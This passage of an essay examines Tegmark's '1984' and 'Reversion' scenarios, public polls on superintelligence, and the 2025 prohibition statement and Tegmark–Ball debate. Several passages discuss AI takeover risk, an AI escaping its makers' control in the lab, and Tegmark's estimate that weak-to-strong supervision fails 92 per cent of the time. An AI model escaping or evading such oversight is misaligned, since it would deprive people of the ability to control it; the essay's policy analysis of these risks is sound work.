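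Even so, people would probably regain industry before natural causes drove them extinct. If regaining industry takes 10,000 years on average and the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 87,000, they regain it first about 90 per cent of the time. With a risk of 1 in 870,000, they do so about 99 per cent of the time. The Sun hardly matters on this timescale, since a billion years is a million times longer than the millennium Tegmark thinks the plan would give humanity.

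The low natural risk could make "Reversion" tempting to someone who cares only about the survival of the species. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at 1 in 6 over the next century, AlterNet reports, and nearly all of it comes from human activity. But even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, that risk to 7.5 billion people would mean about 1.25 billion expected deaths, while "Reversion" is certain to kill about six times as many. To justify that, its supporters would have to appeal to future generations and show that the delay makes humanity's long-term survival more likely. Yet nobody spends the delay working out how to build AI safely, and when the technology returns, no one will remember why the Omegas wanted to get rid of it.

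## What do readers, the public and Tegmark himself prefer?

At the end of chapter 5, Tegmark asks readers whether they have a clear favourite among the twelve scenarios and gives a web address where they can answer. In August 2017, the Future of Life Institute put a survey online to go with the book. Anyone could take part, including people who hadn't read the book.

### The 2017 survey

People first answered questions about when, if ever, AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether that would be a good thing. The next question, "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI", came with an argument in favour, that machine intelligence might improve on everything people love about civilisation, and one against, that the machines might end up controlling us. People also answered questions about who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, whether an AI helper should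 be conscious, what a future civilisation should strive for and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Finally, they chose the society they preferred from the twelve.

The results page covers the first 14,866 people who answered. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives a figure of "over 50,000 people", but lists it among counts of web traffic, so it probably includes visitors who never answered. The institute shows the results as charts, which it promised to update regularly. Neither the annual report nor Frank Diana's *Find out where you Stand on Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post that points readers to the results, gives any percentages. That leaves no dated figures showing how many people chose "1984" or "Reversion", which scenario came first, or how many wanted superintelligence.

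Even exact percentages wouldn't show what the public wanted, because people chose for themselves whether to take the survey. If half the population wants superintelligence, and those people are three times as likely as the rest to answer an online survey about it, 75 per cent of the answers will be in favour, however many people respond. A random sample of 14,866 would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but that figure doesn't account for self-selection. The institute also invited people to take the survey on the same page as the results, so some may have been swayed by seeing how others had answered.

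A survey like this can still show whether people interested in the subject agree with one another. Tegmark reported "no consensus whatsoever" among his friends and colleagues, and a survey of several thousand strangers is a useful way to check whether the same is true outside his circle.

The votes for "1984" would be hard to interpret even in a perfect sample. Someone who wants no superintelligence and no human extinction has only three societies to choose from: a police state, a medieval farming world, or a utopia without property that Tegmark thinks would eventually build superintelligence. The vote for "1984" could be low entirely because people who want the ban object to the police state. The vote for "Reversion" could instead overstate its support, since a visitor who knew it only from Conn's one-line summary could choose an Amish-style life without knowing about the pandemic.

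### The 2025 poll

A better guide to public opinion is a national survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, which the institute reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Participants first read brief descriptions of terms such as "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI". These were the main results:

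| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Don't develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or never develop it | 64% |
| Expert-level AI | Halt until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% |
| Expert-level AI | Never develop it | 17% |
| Either technology | Develop it "as quickly as possible" | 5% |
| Pace of AI development | "Slow, heavily regulated" | 73% |
| Advanced AI | "Immediate pause" until it is proven safe | 64% |

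Only 12 per cent opposed strong regulation. Support for regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before anyone could use it, was about as high as support for slow development.

The institute had an interest in the poll's outcome, since it launched a campaign to prohibit superintelligence three days after publishing the poll on 19 October 2025. (Its website now dates the campaign's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), to the following March.) In the release, Tegmark says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got that number by subtracting the 5 per cent who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100. But 64 per cent wanted a halt or a permanent ban, and the other 31 per cent wanted something in between or had no firm view. The institute also describes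 the 5 per cent as supporters of the status quo, though someone could be fairly content with the way AI is going without wanting it to go as fast as possible.

The question's wording probably raised support too, because people more readily agree that a technology should be proven safe first when the question doesn't mention drawbacks such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. Mentioning them might well lower the figure, but it would have to fall a long way before supporters of racing outnumbered supporters of a halt.

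Independent polls from the same year found similar unease. The institute cites a Quinnipiac University poll from April 2025, in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. In the same poll, 44 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, while 38 per cent expected more good than harm. In a YouGov poll that March, 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race. The Pew Research Center found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These results are better evidence for the 73 per cent figure on regulation than for the 64 per cent figure on a halt, since none of them is about stopping superintelligence. The institute believed its own poll was the first large public survey about superintelligence specifically.

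These results do not show support for "1984". The headline questions were about whether companies should build advanced AI, not about recording phone calls or arresting researchers. Many respondents would probably resent a state that did those things. When the institute asked them to rate reasons against developing advanced AI, they rated the concentration of power among the highest, along with extinction and human enfeeblement. In the YouGov poll, 74 per cent were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies. These answers give little reason to think that respondents want a much greater concentration of power in a world government. Asked who should decide the direction of advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second.

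The poll offers even less evidence of support for "Reversion". People gave solving major social and scientific problems as a top reason to develop advanced AI, which does not suggest that they want to give up technology. Most of those who wanted to stop expert-level AI wanted to do so only until it was proven safe. The 17 per cent who said "never" come closest to supporting the permanent bans in Tegmark's scenarios, but pollsters did not ask them how they would enforce a ban.

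### How Tegmark's position changed

Tegmark names no favourite in the chapter, but he clearly wants neither scenario. He describes the world of "1984" as "stagnant totalitarianism", and he ends by calling life's potential in the cosmos "awe-inspiringly grand". Neither society could fulfil that potential. In 2017 his institute was trying to make AGI safe rather than to stop it. That December it announced a second round of research grants, this time for keeping AI safe as it approaches and passes the human level.

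In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign. He was glad at first that the letter existed, but came to regret his approval. In his *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he complains that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, whether or not that person wanted a pause.

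The statement of October 2025 has no time limit. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* contrasts it with the 2023 letter, which asked for a specific policy on a clear schedule, and considers the breadth of the new statement's coalition its main strength. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and so did Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States.

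Tegmark wants to keep most AI. Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, the organisers' AI-assisted summary of his 2025 talk in Lisbon, reports that he named three "superpowers": intelligence in a particular domain, generality and autonomy. A system with one or two is a controllable tool, like a self-driving car or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A system with all three could replace people entirely. The scheme explains what he fears, but it would make a poor legal definition because generality and autonomy both come in degrees.

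In November 2025, Tegmark explained why he wanted to prohibit superintelligence in a debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira, published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He thought researchers were closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it. He and three MIT students had tried to calculate how often a popular method of control, in which weaker AIs help people supervise stronger ones, would fail. Even in their most optimistic scenario, he said, it failed 92 per cent of the time. He put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if companies could legally release superintelligence without meeting any safety standard. But he wasn't asking for a permanent ban. If people could build superintelligence safely in 20 years instead of recklessly in three, he said, they would be much better off making controllable tools until then.

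### The charge that a prohibition leads to tyranny

During the debate, Shapira asked Tegmark's opponent for the probability that AI would lead to doom, meaning human extinction or something close to it. Tegmark interrupted to ask, "Would a permanent 1984 also count?" So he still had the scenario in mind as an example of a catastrophe.

His opponent was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball thinks a ban could itself produce tyranny. He argues that nobody can learn by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe, so somebody has to build at least large parts of one under controlled conditions. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, which would give it a monopoly. Since the ban would have to cover the whole world, the monopoly might belong to "a global governmental cartel of some kind".

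Ball's cartel would be dangerous because it might have a superintelligence, which makes it more like the Omegas than the officials of "1984", who have none and rule by watching everyone. This danger also explains a remark of his that puzzled some supporters of the statement. Ball said he would have kept quiet if it had opposed superintelligence forever, because he was worried about the part that called for waiting for proof of safety. A permanent ban needs no approved group to do the research. But it has to last much longer, which is why it requires a police state in Tegmark's book.

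Mowshowitz collects several replies to Ball's criticism from when the statement came out. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that it is worth saying something shouldn't happen before working out how to prevent it, and asked why Ball's imagined cartel would be worse than doing nothing. Another critic, Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. Mowshowitz rejects the choice between building superintelligence as soon as possible and creating an organisation with unchecked power. A signatory writing in *The Perpetual Technological Cage* adds that everyone would share the risks of a race while the benefits would go to the United States, China or both. If so, a race could also end with a few people in charge of everyone else.

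These replies show that a prohibition could have results other than the cartel Ball describes, but not how to avoid that cartel. Ball also has a good answer to Tegmark's comparison with child labour, which people were calling to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". He says restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of the risk. Ball put the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. Tegmark's estimate is far higher, though the two weren't estimating quite the same thing. Someone who shares Ball's estimate would think even a small added risk of tyranny isn't worth taking, while someone who shares Tegmark's would accept a good deal of intrusive regulation.

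### What Tegmark would enforce

The enforcement Tegmark describes is much milder than a cartel or a police state. He wants an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines. The law would list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, rather than define superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that the risk was low enough. Ball observed that this was a licensing system rather than a ban. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, likewise says in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

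Ball mainly worries that such an agency would go beyond preventing catastrophes, because unions and threatened industries would press it to block useful systems that cost jobs. He said he wouldn't support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't be concerned about how the votes turned out. An agency that grew in the way he fears would bring some of the stagnation of "1984", but it wouldn't need to monitor people's private communications.

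Medicines regulation mostly controls what companies sell, which is a more serious weakness for preventing superintelligence. An AI that can escape its makers' control is dangerous in the laboratory, before it is a product. Another of Tegmark's examples, the nuclear reactor, fits better. He says the builder must show that the risk of a meltdown is below 1 in 10,000 years before construction starts. A similar rule for AI would require a licence to train the system, and inspectors who could find anyone training one without a licence.

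A national agency also has no power over other countries. In 2017, Tegmark claimed that broad relinquishment needs a totalitarian world state. He now wants to give up only one kind of AI, which doesn't directly contradict that claim, but his reasoning about defectors could also apply to superintelligence.

In 2025 Tegmark answered, as Grace does, that defectors would gain nothing. He distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which a country wins with controllable tools, from a "suicide race" to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to stay out of the second race because it wouldn't let a company build something that might overthrow it. As evidence, he repeated Elon Musk's account of warning senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running their country. Within a month, Tegmark said, China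 introduced its first AI regulations. The story is second-hand, and the timing doesn't show that the warning had any effect. He was also confident that China watches its AI companies much more closely than the United States does, so his hopes for a ban without a world police state depend partly on a police state in China.

His argument has the same weakness as Grace's game, because a government that thought its own scientists had solved the control problem would be reluctant to wait for scientists elsewhere to agree.
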